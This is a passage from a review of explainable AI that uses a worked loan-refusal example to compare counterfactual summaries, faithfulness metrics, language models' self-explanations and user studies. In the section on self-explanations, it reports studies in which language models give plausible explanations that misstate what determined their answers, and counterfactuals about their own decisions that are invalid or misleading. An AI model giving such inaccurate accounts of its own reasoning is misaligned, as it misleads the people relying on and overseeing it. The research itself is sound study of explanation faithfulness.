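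Another reason companies have to prefer black boxes is that competitors could copy a readable model. Zhong and colleagues respond with a method that reveals as little of the model as possible. It states the rule behind a refusal but adds other conditions the applicant meets, so that the explanation covers fewer people. Suppose the bank simply refused everyone with an income below 48. It could tell A that it refuses people with an income below 48 and an unpaid bill. That would be true, but A might pay the bill thinking it mattered.

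Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) criticise Rudin's position and defend approximate explanations in their paper *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They note that people rely on human experts whose explanations don't reproduce how they reached their judgements, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. An approximation may help a doctor predict how a system will respond to different inputs, and it can support a decision when combined with evidence of the system's reliability. However, their main example of better decisions comes from highlighted X-rays, so it isn't direct evidence for global surrogates.

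Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues more narrowly that an imperfect explanation can help scientists, who often care more about the phenomenon than about the model, by suggesting a hypothesis that they then test. Eshbaugh's results show why this testing is essential. The defence doesn't apply to A, who needs to know what this particular model will do and can't run experiments.

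For lending, Rudin's advice is sound wherever a readable model predicts as well as a complex one, which a bank can check by building both. Counterfactuals remain useful with a readable model, because an applicant could have the full formula and still need help finding the easiest change that would get the loan approved.

### One change for many people

Several methods combine the breadth of a surrogate with the practical content of a counterfactual. They look for a few changes that would work for a whole group. The bank refused five of its ten applicants. If only income changes, they need 5, 18, 16, 14 and 6 thousand euros more, in the order of the records. The bank could summarise this in several ways:

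| Summary | Applicants who would get the loan | Their average rise in income |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone earns 6 more | 2 of 5 | 6 |
| Everyone earns 16 more | 4 of 5 | 16 |
| Everyone earns 18 more | 5 of 5 | 18 |
| Each person earns either 6 or 18 more | 5 of 5 | 13.2 |
| Each person earns as much more as they need | 5 of 5 | 11.8 |

A single fixed change leaves some people out unless it is large enough for the person furthest from approval. Rawal and Lakkaraju try to reduce this problem with AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), which produces rules for subgroups. For example, a rule for applicants with an unpaid bill could be "if your debt is above 8, reduce it to 8 and settle the bill", which would work for both A and Applicant 6. AReS picks rules from a large set of candidates by balancing how many people they cover, how often they work, how hard the features are to change and how large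 the changes are. It also limits the number and length of the rules to keep the summary readable.

AReS can estimate how hard each feature is to change by asking experts to compare features in pairs. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which features i and j have costs βᵢ and βⱼ:

probability that an expert judges i harder to change than j = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

If three in four experts thought raising income was harder than settling a bill, the two costs would differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. This would give the bank some basis for a number it otherwise has to invent. Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated the comparisons in their experiments instead of asking experts.

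GLOBE-CE, the method of Ley and colleagues, gives everyone the same direction of change but lets the amount vary:

counterfactual = x + k × δ

Here δ is the shared direction and k is the smallest multiple of it that works for person x. The program tries many random directions of equal cost, keeps the one that works for the most people, and then finds each person's k. The last row of the table is a summary of this kind. Such a summary suits an auditor, who can compare how much change different groups need. But if the shared direction is more income, it doesn't help someone who can only reduce their debt.

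Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024) object in *GLANCE* that giving each person a separate amount produces a long list of different actions. GLANCE instead returns a few fixed changes, like the "6 or 18" row. One version groups similar people, generates several possible changes for the centre of each group, and merges groups whose members or changes are alike. Once it reaches the chosen number of groups, it keeps the change that works for the most people in each. Another version builds a tree, which lets an auditor choose the features that define the groups. The best shared change for a group may not be the best change for anyone in it.

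*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) introduces T-CREx, which, like TREPAN, grows a surrogate tree on the model's outputs. T-CREx searches for large regions where nearly everyone gets the desired outcome. It then matches people to the region that requires the fewest features to change, and breaks ties by choosing the region that contains more people. The resulting explanation shows which features have to change and which have to stay within a given range. In census data, for example, an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week would need to be married and have a degree, while staying between 40 and 51 years old and working no more than 40 hours.

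T-CREx can reproduce the surrogate's mistakes. With the three-split tree from the earlier table, its counterfactual for A would be an income of at least 48, because all four applicants in that region got the loan. But those four earn at least 50, and the ones who owe more than 10 earn at least 60. With an income of 48 and a debt of 14, A would still be refused.

| Method | What it optimises | What A could lose |
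|---|---|---|
| AReS | Coverage, success and low cost, within a short set of rules | No rule may cover A, or the rule may fail |
| GLOBE-CE | The number of people one direction works for, then the smallest amount for each | The direction may be impractical for A |
| GLANCE | The share of people who succeed and their average cost, with few changes | A may have to change more than necessary |
| T-CREx | Few changed features, then well-populated regions | Part of the recommended range may not work for A |

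Different teams have found that AReS often fails on larger datasets. Kavouras and colleagues found that a faster version of it worked for only 6 to 12 per cent of refused people in the Adult census data, and in the CEL benchmark its validity on the same data was 0.17. With four changes allowed, GLANCE worked for at least 94 per cent of people on average in every test, though it sometimes required large changes. Results for GLOBE-CE vary more. For a neural network on home-equity credit data, Ley and colleagues reported that it worked for 93 per cent of people, while Kavouras and colleagues reported 43 per cent, with very large differences between runs.

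Bewley and colleagues found that the stricter version of T-CREx gave the most accurate rules on eight of nine datasets, but Furman and colleagues found very low success rates. This may be because Bewley and colleagues measured accuracy on people already inside a region, whereas Furman and colleagues tested the altered instances. The benchmark also showed that GLANCE's high validity has a drawback, because a shared change can push unusual members of a group into regions with little data.

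A bank may also want to change the distribution of scores in a group, which none of these four methods targets directly. In *DISCOVER*, Gu, Cao and colleagues (2026) search for an altered population whose scores match a desired distribution while its features stay close to the original's. At each step, their program edits only the records that contribute most to the remaining mismatch. This could help a bank plan a policy for a group, but it doesn't aim to find the easiest way for each member to get a loan.

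Group summaries have been most useful for finding unequal treatment. Rawal and Lakkaraju built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as others. Ninety per cent of the participants who read AReS's summary noticed a bias, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw averages of individual recommendations.

Ley and colleagues then tested a harder case, in which the model's rules were stricter for women but most rejected men needed a more difficult change than most rejected women. Seven of the eight participants who used AReS reported a bias in the recommended changes, but none described it correctly. Seven of the eight who used GLOBE-CE did, because its summary also showed how many people each rule applied to. Both studies were small, and the researchers' own method did better in each, but the second identifies a specific omission that auditors can correct by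 asking how many people each rule applies to.

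## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. A surrogate's fidelity is one measure of it, but other kinds of explanation need other tests. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human participants and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. Researchers rarely have a correct explanation to compare with, because that would require knowing how the model reaches its outputs. They also can't judge faithfulness by eye, because if a heat map suggests that an image classifier recognised a bird by the sky behind it, the map may be wrong or the classifier may really be relying on the sky.

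### What each explanation implies

A test has to check what an explanation implies about the model, and the explanations the bank could give A imply different things:

| Explanation of A's refusal | What it implies | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: an income of 54 | The model approves A at that income | Run the model once |
| The same, described as the smallest change | The model refuses A after any smaller change | Search all the smaller changes, or prove that none works |
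| Slopes: 1 for income, −1 for debt, 0 for the bill | Small changes to one feature move the score at these rates | Run the model on slightly altered copies of A |
| Shapley values against R: −12, −11 and −5 | These are the average effects of switching each feature from R's value to A's | Recalculate them from the eight combinations of A's and R's values |
| A list of reasons, such as "your income and your debt" | Perhaps that these were enough for a refusal, or perhaps that A would have got the loan without them | Depends on the reading |
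| A global surrogate | A simple rule makes nearly the same decisions as the model | Measure its fidelity |

Only a plain counterfactual can be checked with a single run of the model, which is an advantage. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) call a tool "inherently faithful" if running the model shows whether its main claim is true and the explanation uses that result instead of an approximation. Editing an input and running the model again meets this definition. So does a counterfactual search that accepts a change only if it changes the model's decision, which is why they include MACE. They class SHAP as useful but potentially noisy, and note that an inherently faithful tool may be less informative than other methods.

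### How a true counterfactual can mislead

Suppose another bank looked only at income and approved everyone who earned at least 54. It would give A the same counterfactual as A's own bank. Paying off debt can secure the loan at A's bank but would make no difference at the other. Running either model at an income of 54 gives an approval, so A can't use this check to tell which kind of bank made the decision.

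Even if two counterfactuals are valid, the points between them may not be. For example, if A settled the bill and went halfway towards both an income of 54 and a debt of 8, A would have an income of 46, a debt of 11 and a clean file. The score would be 35, and the bank would refuse A again.

Even the nearest counterfactual shows only that the model approves at one point and refuses at every point closer to the applicant's own. An applicant who guesses where the rest of the boundary between approval and refusal lies may be wrong even though the bank told the truth.

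### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Kim and colleagues use inherently faithful tools to check a language model's explanations of another model. Their system, FAX, first drafts an explanation from the outputs of several tools. It then splits the draft into separate claims, checks the evidence for each, and plans up to three tests for any claim whose evidence is doubtful. These should be tests that the claim could fail. FAX keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and doesn't present undecided claims as facts.

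For example, the draft explanation for A might be that the bank refused the loan mainly because of the unpaid bill. FAX would change the bill to settled and run the model again. The score would stay at 24, so FAX would drop the claim. But the claim "the unpaid bill made no difference" would pass the same test, although settling the bill changes the score by 10 points once the debt is down to 8. Kim and colleagues warn that "verified" does not mean correct in general, since FAX tests claims only in particular situations.

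The researchers tested FAX on three agents that play Crafter, an open-world computer game. Training had rewarded one agent for finding diamonds and another for collecting items, and had penalised the third for attacking monsters. They used FAX and several alternatives to answer 41 questions about the agents' behaviour. A language model used each answer to make five predictions of what the agent would do in an altered situation, and the researchers ran the agent to check them.

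| Method | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|
| FAX | 46% |
| A dashboard showing the tools' outputs | 20% |
| The same system as FAX, without the checks | 17% |
| The same system, with the language model reflecting on its draft instead of testing it | 18% |

The unchecked explanations scored near the maximum for fluency and relevance, so neither quality was a sign of faithfulness. The checks increased FAX's token (word fragment) use from 14,900 to about 38,700 per question. Because the test's predictions come from the explanation, an explanation with a few simple claims may be tested with easier questions than one with more numerous or complex claims.

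A second experiment shows how general knowledge can raise scores on a test meant to measure faithfulness. On three well-known tabular datasets, including German credit, a language model without explanation tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. The language model could probably predict what a typical model would do from general knowledge of diabetes, crime and credit. Kim and colleagues then removed each model's most important feature and retrained the model. FAX scored 0.71 on the retrained models, while the language model without tools fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures). A good test should therefore include behaviour that an informed outsider would not expect, such as the bank's sudden 10-point penalty when a debt passes 10.

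### Formulas for faithfulness

An attribution implies many predictions at once, so a test has to combine them into a score. One such score is infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019:

infidelity = average over changes I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here x is the instance, φ is the list of attributions, s is the score, and I is the change subtracted from x. The product φ · I is the change in score that the attributions predict, and the square brackets contain the actual change. Lower infidelity is better. The tester has to choose which changes to average over.

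A list of reasons has no numbers to make predictions with. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two metrics for such lists in 2020, when the "reasons" were words selected from a text. They called the selection a rationale:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the rationale kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the rationale removed)

In these formulas, s is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class. Sufficiency should be low, because the selected words alone should produce almost as high a score as the whole text. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing those words should lower the score.

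For A's refusal, s can be the number of points the score falls below 40, which is 16. Removing a feature here means replacing its value with applicant R's, because an income can't be deleted from an application the way a word can be deleted from a text.

| Reason given | Score if only this feature keeps A's value | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score if only this feature takes R's value | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
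|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 16 | 36 | 12 |
| Debt | 36 | 12 | 30 | 6 |
| Unpaid bill | 42 | 18 | 24 | 0 |

Debt is the best single reason by sufficiency, because the bank would refuse R if R owed as much as A, but would narrowly approve R if R earned as little as A. Income is the best single reason by comprehensiveness, because raising A's income to R's level adds 12 points, while cutting A's debt to R's level adds only 6. The two metrics rank income and debt in opposite orders, although both calculations are correct.

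### Why metrics disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals don't require a strange model. In their example, the model has four yes-or-no features, and switching a feature on never lowers the score. They compare three attributions of the same output, using each attribution's top two features as its rationale:

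| Attributions of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric has a different winner. To explain why, Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness metric into three choices:

1. Comparisons: which altered inputs to run the model on.
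2. Assessment: what counts as a good result for the explanation in each comparison.
3. Aggregation: how to combine the results into one number.

They rewrite eight published metrics in this form. Attributions do well on some, such as infidelity, if they predict how the score will change. An explanation does well on others, such as comprehensiveness, if disturbing the features it names changes the score. It does well on a third group, which includes sufficiency, if those features support the output by themselves or if disturbing the other features makes little difference.

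The credit model shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose we replace some of A's values with R's. We can predict the effect by multiplying A's slopes by the changes, or by adding up the Shapley values with their signs reversed.

| What A changes to R's value | Actual rise in the score | Slopes predict | Shapley values predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Debt | 6 | 6 | 11 |
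| Bill | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Income and debt | 18 | 18 | 23 |
| Income and bill | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Debt and bill | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| All three | 28 | 18 | 28 |

If A settles the bill and cuts the debt to 8, the score rises by 16. The Shapley values predict this exactly, while the slopes predict a rise of only 6. If A only settles the bill, the score doesn't change. Here the slopes are right and the Shapley values are 5 points too high. Each explanation wins one test, and changing any of the three choices can change the overall winner:

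| Choice | Slopes win with | Shapley values win with |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (average squared error) | The three single changes: 0 against 16.7 | All seven changes: 14.3 against 28.6 |
| Assessment (averaged over all seven) | The share of exact predictions: 5 in 7 against 3 in 7 | The squared error: 14.3 against 28.6 |
| Aggregation (squared errors for all seven) | The median: 0 against 25 | The mean: 14.3 against 28.6 |

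With absolute errors instead of squared ones, the two explanations tie on average. Another metric, faithfulness correlation, measures how closely the predicted and actual changes rise and fall together across all sets of features of a chosen size. For single features, the correlation is 1.00 for the slopes and 0.92 for the Shapley values; for pairs, it is 0.33 and 0.66, respectively.

All eight metrics judge an explanation by how the model responds to altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they calculate different quantities. Shanklin and colleagues reject both the view that only one of the metrics measures real faithfulness and the view that all of them are imperfect measurements of the same thing. They argue that the requirement to be faithful is incomplete until somebody decides what the explanation should tell its reader. That decision depends on the explanation's form,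 its purpose, and the rules about what it must disclose, which they illustrate with the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants.

This is persuasive for attributions, which people do read in several ways. It also helps in the case of A, who mainly wants to know which plans would lead to a loan. The test should therefore compare plans A might carry out and check whether the predicted decision is right, rather than measure the size of the error. On the seven changes in the table, slopes and Shapley values each give six correct decisions. The slopes wrongly predict a refusal if A cuts the debt and settles the bill. The Shapley values wrongly predict a loan if A earns 50 and settles the bill, when the score would be 36. Wrongly expecting a loan would probably harm A more than overlooking a way to get one, which is a reason to prefer the slopes here, although the plan they get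 wrong is the only one that would work without a change in income.

The framework doesn't specify which metric to use, and it leaves out tests that retrain the model. Shanklin and colleagues apply it only to attributions and rationales but think a similar analysis might extend to counterfactuals. A counterfactual's validity fits the same form, with one comparison, one yes-or-no assessment and nothing to aggregate. It leaves less room for disagreement because the counterfactual determines the comparison. A company can make explanation tools mislead an auditor, so the auditor should choose the test and run it on the model the company actually uses.

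### Language models that explain their own answers

A large language model can generate a convincing reason for its answer that has little to do with what determined the answer. Because the reason is text, with no numbers to put into a formula, researchers often test whether it helps somebody predict the model's other answers. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but the explanation would be excellent if it were accurate, because anyone could use it to predict when the model would refuse.

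Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a large test on this idea. A language model receives a short description of a person and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, with an explanation. A second model, the predictor, sees the answer and has to guess what the first model would say about a similar person. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

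normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor knows that the bank refused A and must guess its decision on four altered applications: an income of 54, a debt of 8, a settled bill, and a debt of 8 with a settled bill. The bank would approve the first and the last, so a predictor who guesses "refuse" every time gets two right. After reading that A would have got the loan with a debt of 8 and no unpaid bill, the predictor also gets the last one right. Accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25/0.5, or 50 per cent. If all four questions had been about income alone, the same true explanation would have produced no gain.

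Mayne, Kang and colleagues took their questions from real records that differed from the original person in at most two features, which avoids most impossible combinations of features. They used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results of five predictors.

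Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. Even the best model's explanations therefore left nearly two thirds of the predictors' errors. The average gain varied from 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes. Some errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers estimated that no explanation could achieve a gain above 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B, and they measured a gain of 36 per cent.

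Some explanations misled the predictors. In roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that it would continue.

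### Whether the explanation is really about the model

An explanation may be helpful just because it contains good general information about the question. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations still gave gains of 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own, so a model with no access to the one being explained could provide around nine tenths of the benefit.

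Two studies by Hong and Roth also show how much the result depends on the test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), people and language models predicted a model's answers to yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. Explanations made both groups more accurate. A weaker predictor model improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15, since the stronger model already predicted more answers correctly without help. A short reason given after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning.

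The second study, Hong and Roth (2026), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compares self-explanations directly with feature attribution. Three small open models answered questions about short passages, and a predictor then guessed their answers to other questions about the same passages. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

| What the predictor received | Rise in exactly correct predictions |
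|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 points |
| The sentence with the highest attribution | 10 to 17 points |
| A reason the model gave after answering | 3 to 4 points |
| The highest attribution, rewritten in fluent prose by a language model | about 2 points |
| The single word with the highest attribution | −1 to 1 point |

This time step-by-step reasoning was far better than a reason given afterwards. The attributions were useful when they identified a whole sentence but nearly useless when they identified a word. Making them more fluent did not help. But one model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions by 24 points for its own answers and by an average of 18 points for the other models', so much of its value probably came from pointing out what the passage said.

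*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes and other odd behaviour that models showed on real users' prompts. Its program, CHIVE, looks for an unexpected response, edits the prompt in several ways, and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of the results in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma 3 made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had caused the error, and the edited prompt is a counterfactual explanation of it that anyone can check.

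Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, all of which had helped to find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. None of the tools improved its predictions. The output of one tool usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that the first caused the second in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where this was true.

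Training worked better. Two models trained on CHIVE's results predicted the effects of edits on their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did. To test whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This doesn't refute the small advantage that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found, since the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that any such advantage is hard to find. When models were trained to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

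Another approach is to build the explanation into the model, as Rudin recommends for tabular data. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model that routes its predictions through more than 33,000 labelled concepts. The contributions of the concepts and a remainder add up exactly to the model's score for each word. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of the averages for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The exact sum does not show that each label correctly describes what its concept responds to, so the labels need a separate test.

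### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A user can also ask a language model what change to the input would have changed its answer. The user can easily test the model's claim by giving it the altered input in a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models sometimes had difficulty producing a counterfactual. When they did produce one, their prediction for it often contradicted their explanation.

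Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked both whether the counterfactuals were valid and whether they were as small as possible. They made three simplified datasets, on income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features and between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases each. Because they could ask a model about every case, they knew exactly where its answers changed and which counterfactual was nearest. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3. These are the results for o3:

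| Request | Valid counterfactuals | Average distance beyond the nearest counterfactual, as a share of the largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any counterfactual | 100% | 16% (income), 42% (house prices), 50% (heart disease) |
| The smallest possible change | about 40% | 1 to 2%, counting only valid ones |

Without further instructions, the models made changes so large that they were almost certain to change the prediction. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46 per cent of its answers were the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of rooms and floors. This is like telling A to have an enormous income, no debt and a clean file, which is valid but useless. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually made changes that were too small, like telling A that an income of 45 would be enough when it would not.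 On average, they found the exact nearest counterfactual 3 per cent of the time without this instruction and 15 per cent of the time with it.

The researchers tested Llama 3.3 with different wording and other measures of distance, and got much the same results. Random variation in its answers was not the main cause of its failures. When they rephrased the income question in 50 ways, 91 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed every time. All seven models are now several generations old, and current ones may do better, especially if they can run tests before answering.

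Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a similar test on text. Ten open models, with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, classified film reviews or judged whether one sentence follows from another. They then edited the text to try to reverse their own answer. The share of edits that succeeded in doing so rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words people had marked as important.

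Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The smallest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, so both results could be true if size helps mainly among small models. The simulatability results fit this pattern, since they improved steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

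The edits in the text experiment were mostly close to the original reviews, but Kalyvas and colleagues couldn't tell how much closer a counterfactual might have been, because nobody can list every possible review. They also found that changing how a model is asked for an explanation can make the explanation look better but be less faithful. When a model had to name the key evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence, the edits were smaller and matched people's judgements better, but they reversed the model's answer less often.

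These failures are compatible with the positive results on simulatability, because predicting a model's answers for similar cases doesn't require knowing exactly where they change. "Your income is too low for your debts" would help somebody guess that the bank would refuse A at an income of 40 and approve A at 70, but it wouldn't reveal that the limit is 54. A language model's own counterfactual could give an income that is too low or one that is valid but far higher than A needs. Running the model again would reveal the first error, but only a search would reveal the second.

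## Whether explanations help the people who read them

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still fail to help its reader. A loan applicant might read a correct counterfactual that mentions both an unpaid bill and a debt, settle the bill but forget the debt, and be refused again. Few researchers check whether explanations help their readers. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, of which only 21 per cent included any test with users.

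### What the studies measure

Studies with users measure several different outcomes, and an explanation can improve one without improving the others.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People rate how clear, satisfying or trustworthy the explanation is | People may like an explanation that teaches them nothing |
| Predicting the model | People guess the model's output for new or altered inputs | People may learn to predict the model without deciding any better |
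| Better decisions | Researchers compare people's answers with the truth, such as a house's real price | People can improve just by copying a good model |
| Appropriate reliance | Researchers count how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice | The test needs enough cases where the model is wrong |
| Finding a workable action | People choose between possible changes, or try to carry one out | Choices about an imagined loan may differ from real ones |

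*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two forms of prediction test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and guesses the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person reads an explanation of one output and guesses the output for an altered input, as in the tests of language models' explanations of themselves.

How often people agree with a model is a poor measure of how well they rely on it. Suppose a model is right about six of ten loan applications. A loan officer who always follows it makes six correct decisions. A colleague who follows it on five of the six applications it gets right and one of the four it gets wrong makes eight correct decisions, despite agreeing with it only six times.

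*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, eight of which reported how often people agreed with the AI. That figure alone doesn't show whether people agreed with right advice or wrong advice. Many experiments therefore also count over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice.

Two more precise measures compare people's decisions before and after they see the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since these don't show whether the person can recognise good advice.

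### The case from psychology

Researchers often cite a psychological argument for counterfactual explanations. Tim Miller argued in a 2019 review that everyday explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, and a counterfactual addresses that contrast.

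The other argument comes from Ruth Byrne, who studies how people imagine alternatives to what happened and use them to work out causes. A person who hears a counterfactual has to think about the real situation and the imagined one. Warren, Byrne and colleagues describe eye-tracking experiments in which people looked at one picture when they heard a causal statement but at several when they heard a counterfactual. Thinking about both possibilities might help a reader see what a decision depended on.

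Counterfactual thinking takes effort. When people reflect on an imagined bad event, they produce twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones. When they imagine how an accident could have turned out differently, they seldom change continuous quantities such as time or speed. This could be a problem for lending, where counterfactuals often change an income or a debt.

Warren and colleagues tested the effect of explanations on 127 volunteers, using a simulated app that predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features, including units of alcohol drunk, body weight and whether the person had a full stomach. In training, participants guessed the app's answer for each person and then saw the correct answer. Some also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been within the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Others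 saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A control group saw only a description of the outcome. All participants then predicted the app's answers for new people without help.

The counterfactual group predicted more accurately than the control group but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, no more accurately than the causal group. It was still more satisfied with its explanations and trusted them more than the causal group did. A company that chose between the two by asking users would therefore have picked counterfactuals, even though they taught people no more. Participants also learned more easily from explanations about categories, such as whether someone had a full stomach, than from explanations about numbers.

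### Predicting what a model will do

An earlier experiment compared counterfactuals with feature attribution and rules. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics to predict a model's outputs, first without explanations and then with them. The method they called Decision Boundary showed a path of changes from the instance to a counterfactual. On census data about income, the students started at about 71 per cent correct, and their accuracy changed as follows:

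| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 points | ±8.8 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 points | ±10.1 |
| Anchor, an if-then rule | +5.0 points | ±8.6 |
| Prototype, a similar typical case | +1.7 points | ±10.1 |
| All four combined | +0.3 points | ±10.3 |

Only LIME had a clear effect. This might be because a student can apply LIME's weights to a new case, whereas a path to a counterfactual describes only one way across the decision boundary. But the margins of error are wide enough that the path might have improved accuracy by 15 points or reduced it by 5, so the experiment doesn't establish that LIME is better.

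The students also rated each explanation. They gave the combined explanation one of the highest ratings, yet it barely changed their accuracy on these data. More generally, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations went with better predictions.

Counterfactuals did better in other experiments. In 2023, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer found in an experiment called the Alien Zoo that counterfactuals improved both people's performance and their opinion of how useful the explanations were. In 2022, the same researchers found that people in an abstract task learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from ones that resembled the data. Plausibility may matter less in such tasks, where people have no experience of what is normal, than in decisions about incomes and debts, where they do.

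Making an explanation more correct doesn't always help its reader. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that resembled feature attributions and were 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct. People predicted less accurately when the explanations were 70 per cent correct than when they were fully correct, but no worse at 55 per cent than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

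### Single values or ranges

*Improving understanding and trust in AI*, by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), compares point counterfactuals with interval counterfactuals. 236 online participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with the help of a random forest, which they knew only as "the AI". One group received no explanation, and another received importance scores from SHAP. A third received point counterfactuals, each giving a single set of changes that would lower the AI's estimate by €50,000. The fourth received interval counterfactuals, which gave a range for each feature.

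Each participant stayed in one group and completed three blocks of tasks:

| Block | What participants saw | What they did | Result compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 houses) | The house's features, the AI's price and the explanation | Estimated the real price | Smaller errors with intervals only |
| 2 (20 houses) | The features only, with the AI's price and the explanation shown afterwards | Estimated both the real price and the AI's price | No significant difference for any group |
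| 3 (30 houses) | The features, with three of the ten hidden for half of the houses | Chose between the AI's estimate and their own | More choices of the AI with intervals, but only when all the features were visible |

In the first block, the interval group made smaller errors than the control group, by roughly a sixth of a standard deviation (coefficient −0.164, p < 0.05). The errors were also smaller with point counterfactuals (−0.123, p = 0.079) and importance scores (−0.097, p = 0.163), but those differences were not significant at the 5% level. The researchers had transformed and standardised the errors, so the coefficients have no direct equivalent in euros.

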